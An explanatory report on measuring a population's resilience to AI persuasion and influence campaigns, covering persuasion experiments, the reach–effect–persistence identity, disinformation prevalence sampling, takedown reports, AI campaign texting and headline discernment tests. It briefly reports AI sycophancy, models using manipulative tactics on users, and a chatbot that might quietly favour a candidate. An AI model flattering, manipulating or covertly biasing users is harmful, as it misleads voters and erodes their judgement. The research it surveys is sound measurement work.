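# Measuring a society's epistemic resilience to AI persuasion campaigns

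## What epistemic resilience means and what a measure must capture

Epistemic resilience is a population's capacity to keep forming accurate beliefs and well-placed trust while others try to distort them, and to recover afterwards. Platow, Hirst and colleagues (2026) use another name for much the same thing in *Information resilience*, a report to Australia's National Science and Technology Council, which describes the capacity to "ward off or recover from" the damage that misinformation does.

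Many attempts to distort belief are influence operations, which are coordinated, usually covert efforts by a state or other group to shift opinion or behaviour. These operations used to need people to write the posts and answer the replies. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text to write messages and hold conversations, and can now do much of that work. Researchers in this field use the word "persuasion" broadly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. LLM persuasion is any such influence from an LLM, whether the model drafts a leaflet for thousands of readers or argues with one voter for ten minutes.

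Vulnerability is whatever makes a population easier to sway or slower to recover. Platow and colleagues list distrust of a communication's source, poor schooling and social isolation among its causes. Resilience is hard to measure because a population can stay vulnerable for years without visible harm if nobody exploits the vulnerability.

### Epistemic security and epistemic risks

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues approached the problem through crisis planning in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020), a report for the Alan Turing Institute. They called a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. They listed four pressures on those processes, only the first of which involves an enemy: "adversaries and blunderers" can interfere more easily than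 before; an abundance of information spreads attention thin; insular communities form quickly and reject challenges to their views; and new technology makes it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust. The report also recommended methods to monitor changes in these systems and to detect hostile action quickly during a crisis, an early version of the tracker that people now want.

In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Seger (2023) argued that a society's epistemic security should be judged by whether it is enough to prepare for and respond to the crises the society faces, and that the level required is rising. A steady score on an index would therefore not be reassuring if crises were getting harder to handle.

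*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), written by thirty researchers including Seger and Yoshua Bengio, has since widened the subject from crises to the everyday use of AI. It defines AI epistemic risks as the danger that AI will leave humanity as a whole less able to get its facts right, think soundly and keep its sources of information in good order, and it describes three mechanisms.

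People can misuse a model for political or economic manipulation, but a model can also cause the same harm without anyone intending it, for instance through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the form most relevant to resilience, in which a person adopts a belief mainly because an AI system endorsed it, or holds on to the belief because the system keeps affirming it. There is also some experimental evidence of a loss of ability. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that AI assistance made people less likely to stick at a task and worse at working on their own.

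Feedback loops arise because people absorb what AI systems write, and developers then train new systems on what people write. Yang and colleagues argue that these loops already make ideas more alike and may eventually split them into separate camps. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models such a loop mathematically. In the model, when social spread and retraining are linked strongly enough, small errors grow over time and collective knowledge gets worse, even though nobody is malicious or irrational. This result does not show how strong the loop is in any actual country.

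Yang and colleagues think the mechanisms probably amplify one another. Someone who has stopped checking claims, for instance, is an easier target for a campaign. Persuasion experiments supply most of the numbers in this field but address only one of the three mechanisms. This is a problem for measurement because offloading could reduce a population's resilience even in years when nobody ran a campaign.

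### State and response

A survey can record what a population believes today and whom it trusts. For example, *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) cites a finding that 43% of Britons believe the government is trustworthy. That figure doesn't show how far trust would fall under attack or how soon it would recover.

Suppose 80% of adults in one country know that a vaccine is safe, and 70% do in another. A false story about the vaccine then spreads in both. In the first country the figure drops to 60% and stays there, while in the second it drops to 67% and returns to 70% within a month. The second country is plainly more resilient, but a ranking based on what people knew before the story would put the first ahead. A population may hold accurate beliefs only because no one has yet tried hard to change them.

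Real shocks look like this too. In 2019, as Seger recounts, false rumours about the stability of the British bank Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp. A real fall in the bank's share price made them credible, and customers withdrew money from a solvent bank. After a violent attack in Southport in 2024, official information came slowly, and invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in its absence before riots broke out. How quickly reliable information arrives is part of a society's response, and a survey of attitudes taken in a quiet month would not measure it.

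*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines epistemic resilience more exactly, for networks of artificial agents. A network is resilient if, after the facts change, its agents reach the correct belief within a set time and then hold it for at least a further set time. These requirements can conflict, since agents that wait for conclusive evidence recover more slowly but hold their beliefs more stably. The definition carries over well enough to people, so a measure of response needs to capture how far accurate belief falls, how long it takes to recover and whether the recovery lasts.

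The state of people's beliefs can also improve without their capacity to judge new claims improving. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants came to believe less misinformation but had no lasting gain in discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. That skill would protect them from the next false claim. Several published indexes rank countries on resilience to disinformation, and it matters a good deal whether each one measures state or capacity.

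A society's response to a shock can be observed only when one occurs, but researchers can study imagined shocks without waiting. For *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), experts worked through hypothetical crises, including a bank run, and mapped where the flow of information would break down. Such exercises reveal weak points but do not produce a number that can be compared from year to year.

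### A small shock on purpose

A randomized survey experiment produces a numerical estimate of a message's persuasive effect. Researchers recruit hundreds or thousands of people and randomly assign each to receive either the persuasive message or something irrelevant. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, in age, politics and even traits the researchers didn't ask about. Both groups then answer the same question, and the difference between their average answers is the estimated effect.

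*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 5,198 Americans. Some chatted with an LLM that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition rate at state colleges, while a placebo group watched a video on an unrelated subject. Immediately afterwards, support for the policy was about 13 percentage points higher in the chatbot group than in the placebo group (for example, 53% instead of 40%). A month later, it was about 5 points higher.

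Persuasion studies can report two different kinds of result as "10 points". Chen and colleagues counted the share of people who supported the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had British adults rate their agreement on a percentage scale and compared the average ratings. A 10-point rise on that scale could mean that everyone agreed slightly more with an idea and no one changed sides.

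The choice of control group also affects the result. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that leaned to one side, so the measured effect is the extra movement that a conversation adds to slanted reading. The same conversation would probably look stronger compared with an unrelated video. In experiments that run for weeks, dropout can also distort the result. If the treatment annoyed some participants and they left, those who remained would look more persuaded than the original group was. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) checks for this by comparing response rates: at the first measurement after treatment, 81.2% of participants responded in both the control and treated groups.

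### From one conversation to a whole population

An experiment gives the effect on people who received the message. In the world most people never receive it. Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller: a voter must first receive a message and only then can accept it. Adding decay over time gives a simple accounting identity:

population effect = reach × persuasive effect × persistence

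Reach is the share of the population that receives the campaign's messages, the persuasive effect is the average change among those who do, and persistence is the fraction of that change left after a stated time. For example, if a campaign reaches 5% of a country and moves those people by an average of 10 points, the average change across the whole population is 0.5 points (0.05 × 10). If 40% of that change remains some months later, the average is then 0.2 points (0.5 × 0.40). If the points are percentage points of support for a policy, a 0.2-point change in an electorate of 50 million is a net gain of 100,000 supporters.

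Because the terms are multiplied, a very small value in any of them makes the total small. In Chen and colleagues' own trial, advertisements on Meta's platforms invited people to talk to a chatbot. The model's side of each conversation cost about five cents, but advertising brought the total to $3.68. In a second round, which paid people a dollar to take part, 73 of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The persuasive effect in the formula also has to be the effect in ordinary life, not the effect on paid participants who have promised to pay attention. When Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of their video's effect would remain if it ran as an online advertisement, the median guess was 14%.

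The identity leaves out how campaigns spread, interact and affect small groups. People repeat what they hear, so a campaign that reaches 5% directly may reach many more secondhand, which makes the product too low. Opposing campaigns can make it too high. If two cancel each other out, the average stays where it was, though each side may have hardened its views. Averages also hide small groups, and Platow and colleagues point out that a large enough misinformed minority can stall a decision even when the majority has its facts right.

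The most serious omission is trust. *Misinformation as strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) describes misinformation meant to erode shared standards of truth rather than promote a particular opinion. Such a campaign could succeed completely without changing people's answers to any policy question. *Exploring epistemic security* (Seger, 2022) describes a related case. Once people know that convincing fake video exists, a politician can dismiss a real video as fake, and a Malaysian cabinet minister escaped blame by doing so.

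### Movement and harm

Even if the identity perfectly measured a two-point shift in a country's average opinion, that shift would not show that anything had gone wrong. A doctor who explains a vaccine's safety record moves opinion, and so does a chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory. A population that no argument could shift would score perfectly on resistance but would be unable to learn.

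Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and leaves people free to weigh them, from manipulation, which bypasses people's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They also separate process harm, which manipulation does even when it fails, from outcome harm, which occurs when it changes a person's beliefs or actions to their detriment. In their experiments, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people, so neither can be used as a proxy for the other. When a question has a factual answer, researchers can measure whether people moved towards it or away from it. Policy questions often have no right answer, so researchers have to examine the messages instead, checking whether their claims were accurate and whether the sender was hiding something.

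### What a good measure needs

A measure is valid if it tracks what it is supposed to track. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for rating the political risk of its o1 model largely by how persuasive raters thought its messages were. Such ratings rarely correlate with how much a message changes minds. A measure that is valid in one country may also not be valid in another, since Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in Britain, the United States and India.

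A measure is repeatable if a second reading, taken the same way, can be compared with the first. The field is weak on repeatability. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review for the British government, found many small studies and no standard framework for measurement. Platow and colleagues note that researchers infer resilience from whatever suits the intervention they are testing, from how people navigate web pages to how they judge credibility. Two studies from different years cannot show a trend if they infer resilience from different things.

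Ordinary opinion polls are too small to detect the 0.2-point shift in the example above. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Detecting the shift by comparing two polls, with opinion split near the middle and the usual statistical standards, would take about a million respondents in each. An experiment can detect a 10-point effect with about 400 people in each group. It is therefore far more practical to measure reach, persuasive effect and persistence separately and multiply them than to look for their product in opinion polls.

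Finally, a measure needs a baseline from before the shock. A survey taken after Southport could not establish how many people had already been ready to believe the invented stories. The baseline needs a series of readings, because offloading and feedback loops may be gradually changing the population, and a single reading cannot separate that change from the effect of a campaign.

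## Measuring how many people a campaign reaches

Reach is the first term of the accounting identity. Facebook and TikTok know which posts their users saw but rarely tell outsiders, so researchers have to estimate reach from samples of posts, from the operations that companies happen to catch, and from surveys. Depending on the study, false information makes up a quarter of what people see or less than 0.2%. Both figures can be right because they are shares of different things.

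### Sampling what people see

One of the most thorough attempts is SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a project that the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback runs with other European fact-checkers and a Catalan university. SIMODS estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to false or misleading content. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers October 2025 on six platforms (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube) in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

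Fact-checkers first drew up about 100 search terms per language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half of the terms were neutral, such as "Zelensky" or "Covid-19". The rest were ambiguous ("vaccine side effects") or typical of false claims ("climate scam"). The team used these terms to collect about 3.3 million posts with a total of about 18 billion views. An LLM, GPT-4o mini, then filtered out posts unrelated to public affairs, such as celebrity gossip and sports news.

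From the remaining posts, the team drew 500 for each platform in each country, or 12,000 in all. Each post's chance of being drawn was proportional to its views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000. Without this weighting, a false post that few people saw would count as much as one that many people saw.

In each country, one fact-checker labelled every post and a second independently labelled 100 per platform. They settled disagreements by discussion. A post counted as mis/disinformation if it made or clearly implied a verifiably false or misleading claim that could cause public harm. They labelled other posts credible, unverifiable (mostly opinion), abusive, or "borderline", meaning the post supported a misleading narrative without stating an outright falsehood. They set aside irrelevant and deleted posts.

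The weak point is the keyword list, which probably inflates the prevalence figures. The fact-checkers dropped an ambiguous or misinformation-related term if its first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation, so about half the list consists of terms known to return false posts. Weighting by views cannot correct this because it only affects which of the posts already found are selected. The published confidence intervals account for sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of keywords, which researchers in the project have since examined in a separate study.

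### What the platforms refused

Science Feedback used keywords because it could not get random samples. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualified researchers access to data. In December 2024, Science Feedback used the article's provision on publicly available data to ask all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language.

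Only LinkedIn gave Science Feedback a random sample. TikTok and YouTube gave it access to their research interfaces, which let researchers search by keyword or date but cannot produce a random sample. X rejected its application in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the requirements of Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers the "systemic risks" that platforms create. Science Feedback had applied because it was studying one of those risks, the risk to civic discourse. It appealed and later applied again, but X had answered neither by February 2026. For the platforms that gave no access, the team used their search functions and third-party tools. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the same law, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

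Non-public data was even harder to get. In January 2026 Science Feedback filed six requests through a new EU portal, asking how much money accounts earned from the platforms and whether particular posts had contributed to those earnings. It had received no reply by the time it published. Measuring reach would require records of which accounts saw which posts, which are even more sensitive.

### What the samples contained

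Science Feedback has run the measurement twice. *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* summarises the first wave, from spring 2025. The table compares the second wave with the first. "Problematic" covers false, borderline and abusive posts.

| Platform | False or misleading, spring 2025 | False or misleading, October 2025 | Problematic, October 2025 | AI-generated share of false posts, October 2025 |
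|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% | 43% | 24% |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% | 34% | 7% |
| YouTube | 8% | 12% | 27% | 19% |
| X | 11% | 11% | 32% | 4% |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% | 16% | 3% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% | 4% | none found |

The ranking of the platforms barely changed in half a year, which is encouraging for a method that depends on many human judgements. Some of the gap between LinkedIn and the others may come from differences in how its posts were obtained, but that is very unlikely to explain a ratio of 25 to 1.

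These figures measure falsehood in general, most of which doesn't come from campaigns. Health claims, such as that lemon detoxifies the body, made up 43% of the false posts. Claims about the war in Ukraine, where a state has an obvious motive to spread falsehoods, made up about 23%. Fact-checkers cannot tell from a single post whether its author meant to deceive, and Science Feedback doesn't try to. Prevalence therefore describes the background to a campaign, and a campaign could double its output without noticeably changing the total.

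The AI-generated share is best read as a minimum, because fact-checkers looked for synthetic images and video by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text, which is much harder to spot. On TikTok, 25% of the posts in the calculation were false and 24% of those were visibly AI-made, so about 6% of the posts were both. Across all platforms, only 16.5% of false, visibly AI-made posts carried a label. One unlabelled YouTube video with 61,700 views showed an invented doctor recommending honey to raise testosterone. Most experiments on AI persuasion concern written messages and conversations, which this indicator cannot detect.

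Science Feedback also compared low-credibility accounts, which had repeatedly shared false posts, with high-credibility accounts, which shared almost nothing but reliable information. It measured engagement as likes, comments and shares per post for every 1,000 followers. Low-credibility accounts got about 11 times as much engagement as high-credibility ones on YouTube, 10 times as much on X and twice as much on TikTok, while the difference on LinkedIn was not statistically significant. Science Feedback calls this the "misinformation premium" and takes it as a sign that platforms' algorithms amplify misleading content.

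The data don't fully support that interpretation. Accounts in neither credibility group, many of which post mainly opinion, did better than the low-credibility ones on X, TikTok and Instagram. Part of the premium may reflect a preference for strong opinions, or simply a personal voice, over the tone of a news agency. The premium is also a poor guide to total audience. High-credibility accounts on X averaged about a million followers and low-credibility ones about 115,000, so on those averages a post from either kind of account drew roughly 1,300 to 1,400 interactions.

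### A share of what?

The headline figure of 25% for TikTok depends on what goes into the bottom of the fraction:

prevalence = false ÷ (false + credible + unverifiable)

The fraction leaves out borderline and abusive posts. Of every 100 TikTok posts that the fact-checkers could classify, 43 were problematic and 57 were credible or unverifiable. For false posts to make up 25% under the formula, there must have been about 19 of them, since 19 ÷ (19 + 57) = 0.25. Including borderline and abusive posts in the denominator would lower the figure to about 19%. Counting them in the numerator as well would raise it to 43%.

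None of the three is a share of everything a person sees. Science Feedback left out music, cooking and football on purpose, because experts advising on the EU's indicators had recommended comparing disinformation with other content on similar topics. That suits a regulator who wants to know how well a platform informs people about vaccines, but the result is not the share of all TikTok videos that are false. If one video in ten on a user's feed concerned the five topics, false videos on those topics would make up about 1.9% of the feed (19% of a tenth). If that user spent a quarter of all media time on TikTok and saw nothing false elsewhere, the share of the whole media diet would be about 0.5%.

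American studies of the whole media diet have found even smaller shares. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) combined data on television, computer and phone use from 2016 to 2018. News of any kind took up at most 14.2% of Americans' daily media consumption, and fake news took up 0.15%. The study differs from SIMODS in its numerator as well as its denominator. It counted only the output of publishers already known for fake news, so it missed false claims from ordinary users and respectable broadcasters. It also predates TikTok's rise in the United States.

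A source can still reach many people when it makes up a small share of the news they read. In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) tracked Americans' web browsing around the election. Untrustworthy sites made up about 6% of people's news diets on average, but about 44% of adults visited at least one.

Prevalence is the share of views that go to false posts, while reach is the share of people who see at least one. Converting one into the other requires knowing how the views are spread across people. If 100 people each see 10 posts, and 50 of those 1,000 views are of false posts, prevalence is 5%. Reach is 50% if 50 people each see one false post, but only 5% if five people see nothing but false posts. Exposure to Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 was much closer to the second case, with a small minority of users receiving most of it.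 SIMODS measures only views, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Counting the operations that companies catch

Takedown reports start by identifying the people behind a campaign, whereas prevalence studies measure content regardless of who is behind it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has for years published reports on the covert networks it removes, usually listing the number of fake accounts and pages, how many users followed them and how much the network spent on advertising. OpenAI began publishing similar reports in 2024 on operations that used its models to write posts, translate them or produce comments.

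Follower counts can overstate a campaign's audience. In August 2023 Meta announced that it had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages belonging to a Chinese operation known as Spamouflage. About 560,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages, but Meta concluded that the operators had probably bought many of the pages from spammers, with fake followers already attached.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later worked at Meta and then OpenAI, proposed a way to compare operations without relying on follower counts. *The Breakout Scale* (2020) sorts them into six categories by how far their material has travelled:

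1. It stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads either to several communities on one platform or to several platforms, but not both.
3. It spreads to several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside social media pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call to violence.

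An investigator can assign a category quickly from public evidence while an operation is still running. OpenAI's report of May 2024 described five operations that had used its models and put none of them above category 2. AI had made the operators more productive but had not gained them an audience.

The scale ranks operations but does not estimate how many people they reach. A retweet by a minor celebrity can lift an operation to category 5 even if only a few thousand people see it. The scale also assumes that influence spreads from post to post and from community to community. A campaign that held persuasive private conversations with a million voters would rank at the bottom if nobody shared those conversations, even though it reached more people than most operations have.

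A more basic problem is that takedown reports contain only the operations somebody detected. Clumsy networks that reuse text across hundreds of accounts are easier to find than careful ones, so the known cases probably make operators look less competent than they are. Takedowns may rise because there are more operations or because detection has improved, and they may fall because a company has cut its investigations team. Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI can read what an operator asked its model to write but does not control where the text ends up, while Meta can see how a post spread on Facebook but usually not which tool wrote it.

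Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could in principle estimate the total number of operations, including undetected ones. If one team found 20 operations, another independently found 25, and 10 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 50 (20 × 25 ÷ 10). But investigators at different companies share leads, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Operations that are hard for one team to find are also likely to be hard for the other, which lowers the estimate further.

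### Conversations that leave no public trace

Both methods miss private messages. WhatsApp's encryption prevents even Meta from reading them, so researchers rely on users who forward suspicious messages or on large groups that anyone can join. A sample of public posts would not have picked up the WhatsApp rumours about Metro Bank until customers were already queuing.

Political campaigns have begun to use AI to converse with voters by text message. A bot learns the candidate's positions and style, a human usually writes the first text, and the bot takes over when the voter replies. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells such a service, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation for every 100 texts, close to the share of users who talked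 to Chen and colleagues' chatbot after seeing its advertisement. Santalucia said that 5–10% of people reply, and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. By his figures, 0.5–2% of the people a campaign texts have a conversation that long.

Those numbers come from one vendor, which has an interest in them. Outsiders have little to check them against because clients prefer not to go public, according to firms that spoke to NPR. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose the bot in the first message, but this does not create a record that researchers can count. Near the end of the campaign, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of campaigns were using bots that can hold thousands of conversations a day. The bots mostly ask voters what they care about, but some also try to change their minds. The number of texts sent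 far overstates reach, while the number of long conversations may understate it, because a voter can read a persuasive message without answering it.

Voters also go to chatbots themselves, and surveys are the only public evidence of how many do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults by the polling centre AP-NORC in late September 2026. In that poll, 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the November midterms, and 10% had used it or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. Three weeks later, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults, and 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

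The gap between AP-NORC's 21% and Pew's 8% probably comes from the wording, since the margins of error were only 2.9 and 1.5 points. AP-NORC counted people who only planned to use AI, and some respondents may have included AI summaries in search engines. Pew asked about chatbots and current use. Other surveys asked different questions and got different results. In March, 56% of the 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves 44% who did so for some purpose. In May, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of respondents to a survey weighted to match registered voters thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, against 68% for news articles. A tracker could use any of these questions, as long as the wording never changed.

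What people ask chatbots matters as much as how many people ask. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news article on the survey, reports that 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% is about 3% of all U.S. adults (0.40 × 8%). The estimate is rough because the survey included only 427 election users, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.

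Conversations with a chatbot can influence a vote even if nobody is running a campaign. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that reinforces a user's existing leanings, so that the user leaves "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". If a model slightly favoured one candidate, by accident or because someone had tampered with it, that bias could reach everyone who asked it about the race. The bias would not appear in public posts, and only the company that runs the chatbot would hold the transcripts.

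## Measuring susceptibility to false claims

Researchers usually measure how often people believe false stories by showing them a mixture of true and false news headlines and asking whether each one is accurate. The false headlines mostly come from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and the true ones from mainstream news organisations. Participants answer "true" or "false", or rate each headline on a scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate".

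Many studies report only how far people believed false headlines. A low figure is ambiguous, because people who recognise falsehoods and people who doubt everything will both reject the headlines. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues recommended telling these people apart with signal detection theory, a statistical method developed partly to describe how radar operators distinguished aircraft from noise.

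### Discernment and doubt

The theory assumes that every headline gives a reader some impression of how true it is. Impressions of true and false headlines form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, with a lower average for the false ones. The reader calls a headline true when the impression passes a threshold. Discernment is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Response bias is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them.

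Nobody can observe the impressions directly, but two percentages are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate is the share of true headlines that people call true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false headlines that people call true. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

Here d′ ("d-prime") is discernment and c is response bias. The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means people are guessing. A positive c means they lean towards "false", and a negative c means they lean towards "true".

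Suppose people in a country rate 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones as true. Since z(70%) is 0.52 and z(30%) is −0.52, d′ is about 1.05 and c is 0. The government then runs a campaign warning that the internet is full of fakes, and afterward people rate 55% of true headlines and 17% of false ones as true. The z values are now 0.13 and −0.95, so d′ is about 1.08 and c is about 0.41.

| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | d′ | c |
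|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| After the warning | 55% | 17% | 1.08 | 0.41 |

People tell true headlines from false ones about as well as before, but they have become more doubtful and now reject nearly half of the true ones. A ministry that tested only false headlines would report that belief in falsehoods had fallen by more than 40%.

In an experiment reported in *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people explainer videos on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Afterwards, people called more online news false but did not get better at telling true news from false.

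The harm done by the extra doubt depends on how much of the news is false. If 5 of every 100 news items a person reads are false, the person in the example believes 1.5 of those 5 before the warning and 0.85 after it. They reject 28.5 of the 95 true items before the warning and about 43 after it. So for every 100 items, the warning prevents less than one false belief and leads the person to reject about 14 more true items. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, argue on similar grounds that disbelief in true news may now damage people's knowledge more than belief in false news does. This count treats all errors as equal, but one false belief about a vaccine can do more harm than doubting a dozen accurate reports on trivial subjects.

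### A standard test

Until recently, most teams assembled their own headlines without checking that the set measured anything consistently. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) built a standard set the way psychologists build intelligence tests. They had GPT-2, an early LLM, write thousands of false headlines modelled on questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs and misleading posts, and they took real headlines from outlets such as Reuters and the Associated Press. Experts from four countries then sorted 413 candidates into real and fake without being told the answers, and the team dropped those on which the experts disagreed or were wrong. The team then cut the set to 100 headlines, and 409 Americans classified each one as real or fake.

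The researchers used those answers to choose the 20 headlines, ten real and ten fake, that best separated good judges from poor ones over a range of difficulty and topics. The fakes include "The Government Is Knowingly Spreading Disease Through the Airwaves and Food Supply", and the real ones include "Hyatt Will Remove Small Bottles from Hotel Bathrooms by 2021". The test takes about two minutes, and a shorter version has eight headlines.

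The median score was 14 out of 20 among 3,479 Americans and 13 among 1,227 Britons, in samples matched to each country's population by age and gender. Researchers can use these norms to judge whether a new group is typical. When 225 of the original participants retook the test about eight months later, their two scores correlated at 0.58. That is modest for judging one person but less of a problem for a national average, in which individual noise largely cancels out. People with higher scores were also less likely to believe myths about COVID-19 (a correlation of −0.51).

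Maertens and colleagues used the short version of the test to evaluate *Bad News*, an online game that teaches players how misinformation works by having them produce some. After playing, 421 Americans correctly identified an average of 0.28 more of the four fake headlines but 0.17 fewer of the four real ones. Their total score rose by 0.11 out of 8, which was not statistically significant, and they became more distrustful of headlines in general. Earlier evaluations of the game had included few real headlines, so they were poorly suited to detecting this. The trial had no control group, and the players already scored above the national norm, which left them less room to improve. The game also teaches people to spot particular tricks, such as emotional language, and a general test may miss improvement in those skills.

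### Truth Quest

The largest international comparison comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. *The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024) describes a game that 40,765 people in 21 countries played in January and February 2024. The game looks like a social media feed, and players judge whether each claim in it is true. The designers began with more than 25,000 fact-checked claims on health, the environment and international affairs. They removed claims about the participating countries and about well-known controversies such as COVID-19, tested 170 of the rest on Americans and kept 54. They added 12 claims that GPT-4 wrote.

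Players judged claims correctly 60% of the time. They recognised 71% of satire as false, 64% of disinformation (fabrications meant to harm) and 54% of misinformation (falsehoods spread without that intent). They recognised 56% of true claims as true. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss found to be gullible regarding fake news*, Finland, the United Kingdom and Norway did best, while Switzerland came third from last, ahead of Colombia and Brazil.

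The percentage of correct answers depends on both how well players tell true claims from false ones and how inclined they are to doubt, and in Truth Quest it seems to favour doubt. The published averages are consistent with players seeing about five false claims for every true one. With that mix, a player who called everything false would have scored about 83%, well above any country's average. Part of the gap between Finland and Brazil could therefore be a difference in general suspicion. A rough calculation from the averages for true and false claims, assuming every answer was either "true" or "false", puts d′, which measures the ability to tell them apart separately from the tendency to doubt, at only about 0.4 across all countries. Calculating d′ for each country would give a better ranking than the percentage does.

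People who trusted their own ability to recognise false content did no better when tested than people who didn't. Many official surveys, including the EU's Eurobarometer, ask people how confident they are in this ability, but Lesher and colleagues conclude that their answers are a poor measure of it.

Players also found GPT-4's claims easier to judge than human ones. They recognised 74% of its disinformation as false, 10 points more than for human disinformation, with a gap of 4 points in Ireland and 18 in France at the extremes. This is weak evidence about AI-written falsehoods in general, because the feed contained only six false claims by GPT-4 and the designers used them almost exactly as the model produced them. A real operator can generate hundreds of versions and keep the most believable.

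### What the pooled studies show

Two meta-analyses combine the results of many studies. One of them, *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), analysed the raw answers from 31 American experiments, comprising 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people. Participants were right 68% of the time, almost equally often for true and false headlines. The estimated d′ was 1.19, and there was no overall response bias. The paper also examined how characteristics of the reader and the headline related to each measure.

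| Factor | Discernment | Response bias |
|---|---|---|
| Older age | Better | Towards "false" |
| Stronger analytical thinking | Better | Towards "false" |
| Republican rather than Democrat | Worse | Slightly towards "true" |
| More formal education | No clear effect | Slightly towards "true" |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | No clear effect | Towards "true" |
| Reader has seen the headline before | No clear effect | Strongly towards "true" |

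The education result suggests that more schooling alone may not protect a population. The familiarity result matters more for campaigns, because people were much more likely to call a headline true if they had seen it before, whether or not it was true. A campaign can therefore make its claims more believable by repeating them. A general test would not detect this effect because it does not use the headlines the campaign repeated.

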